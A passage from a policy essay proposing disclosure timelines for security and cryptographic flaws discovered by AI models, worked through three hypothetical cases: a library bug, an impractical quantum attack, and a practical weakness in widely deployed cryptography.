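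| Accountability | Weak without an end date | Good if the finder announces the stages | Strong | Weak without independent reviewers |

Accountability and fairness both favour publication, and the case for secrecy depends almost entirely on how quickly defenders can act. A laboratory should so choose secrecy only if it can name the people who will use the extra time and say what they will do with it. The three hypothetical findings below illustrate this rule. Their disclosure sequences are proposals, and the exact number of days matters less than setting a limit on the delay.

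### A flaw that a patch can fix

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in an open source library that thousands of programs use to read image files. An embargo that ends on a fixed date suits this case best, since one group of maintainers can remove the flaw.

| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, after a person has confirmed the flaw | The maintainers | The flaw, how to reproduce it, a suggested patch and the deadline |
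| Day 7 | The largest companies that distribute the library, if the maintainers agree | When to expect an urgent update |
| Day 30 at the latest | The public | The patch, the affected versions and how serious the flaw is |
| Up to 30 days after the patch | The public | Technical details, and how easily current models find the flaw |

The lab should run its rediscovery test before it first reports a flaw. If a cheap model finds the flaw in three out of 20 runs, the maintainers need to know that 30 days may be too long. A lab about to launch a model that finds the flaw easily should either wait for the patch or let the maintainers use the model first.

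The embargo should end early if, for example, there are signs of an attack, someone unconnected with the lab reports the same flaw, or the fix appears in the project's public code. The lab should then publish at least a workaround, such as turning off the affected image format, even if the patch isn't ready.

Maintainers could fairly complain that this schedule leaves volunteers with hard work fixing flaws that the laboratory found easily. Yellow reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Mythos Preview usage credits to partners in its flaw-finding programme. Credits help people find more flaws, but an overworked project may need money to pay an engineer. A laboratory that insists on a deadline should offer to pay for the repair or supply someone to write it. If it can't, it should send fewer reports, starting with the most dangerous flaws.

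### An attack far from practical use

Suppose a model finds a faster quantum attack on a deployed encryption system, but the attack would still take longer than the age of the universe to run. Nobody needs time to write a patch, so full publication is the natural choice. The only reason to wait is to check whether the estimate is right.

On the first day, the laboratory would give the full draft to the system's designers, NIST and about five outside cryptographers. It should draw the cryptographers from a standing panel that it doesn't control, and include somebody whose career doesn't depend on the system. Before publication, the reviewers would answer one question, whether any plausible improvement could soon make the attack feasible on a real machine. Within two weeks, the laboratory would publish the paper, the proofs and the reviewers' estimate together. It would say in the first paragraph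 of its announcement whether ordinary users need to do anything.

The reviewers might instead find that the attack is much closer to practical use than the laboratory thought. The finding would then fall under the next case, and the laboratory would still have the choice.

If rumours spread, the laboratory should stop waiting, as Aaronson suggested for the lattice papers. It could post two sentences the same day, naming the system and stating that the attack is impractical, and release the paper as soon as the files are ready. It should also publish at once if another group announces a similar result.

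Recht would probably object even to two weeks of secrecy, because it makes a harmless result look dangerous. That is true of many results. A finder could publish an attack on a weakened cipher, like Anthropic's on AES, without a private briefing, because experts can see immediately that the full cipher is unaffected. A short review is worthwhile when the attack concerns the real system and a careless headline might persuade people to stop migrating. Recht also doubts that anyone will ever build a useful quantum computer. Defenders can't plan on that, because if he is wrong, they would have no time left to migrate.

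### A deployed system that takes years to replace

The hardest case is a practical weakness in cryptography that millions of organisations use. In an invented example, a government or a rich criminal group that knew the method could build a working attack within three years, while most organisations would need five to migrate. The example implies nothing about the findings of December 2026.

No single option is good enough. Publishing the method would let attackers immediately begin the three years of work they need, but a full embargo would keep most defenders from starting their own five years of work. The proposal is to combine a short embargo with a public warning, then release more detail as the remedy spreads.

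| When | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| First week | A small team at the laboratory and about five outside cryptographers | The method, on isolated computers that record every access |
| Week 2 | Civilian standards bodies and defensive agencies in several countries, at the same time | The affected system, the likely cost of an attack and the reviewers' opinion |
| Weeks 3 to 6 | Makers of the main browsers, operating systems, cloud services and encryption libraries | Which system to replace and how soon, without the method |
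| End of week 6 | The public | What to do, the year by which to assume an attack is possible, what remains safe, who checked the claim and when the next update will come |
| Following months | Operators of hospitals, power grids and payment systems | The name of the system, with practical help |
| When the main vendors' updates are ready | The public | The name of the system |
| Every year after that | The public | More detail, unless an independent panel explains why the method should stay secret |

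The lab should immediately secure the computers that hold the finding. It would start migrating its other products in week 3, when the vendors learn which system to replace, so that it gains no commercial advantage. Before releasing any new model, it should test whether the model can repeat the discovery with its safeguards on. If so, the lab should delay the release at least until the public warning and the vendors' first updates are out. A longer delay would be hard to sustain once rivals had similar models.

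The name of the system will probably not stay secret for long. Valsorda (2026) published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, an interpretation of the agency's advice, the day the advice appeared, and engineers will do the same with any future warning. When browsers begin to drop an algorithm, everyone can see which one it is. The plan therefore treats the name as worth keeping secret for months, and the method for longer.

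If somebody attacks a real system, or the method leaks, the laboratory and the agencies should name the system that day and tell people which uses to stop first. They should write those instructions in week 2, because nobody will have time to write them well in an emergency. If a second laboratory privately reports the same weakness, that is strong evidence that others can find it, and the agencies should move up the year they gave the public, though the report would not require publication. If only the name leaks, it is better to confirm it than to leave people guessing, since attackers will have read the same posts.

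The most serious objection is that the plan gives governments up to five weeks' notice of a weakness that some of their agencies would like to exploit. Withholding the method in week 2 may not prevent this, because a government could demand it, or its own mathematicians might work it out from the name alone. Telling several countries at once makes it harder for one agency to suppress the finding, but it also adds people who could leak it. The best protection is probably for the laboratory to set the date of the public warning before briefing anyone, and to tell every recipient that only an independent panel can postpone it, once and for a stated period. A government with the legal power to stop publication could still overrule that promise, though the sealed record would at least show later that it had done so.
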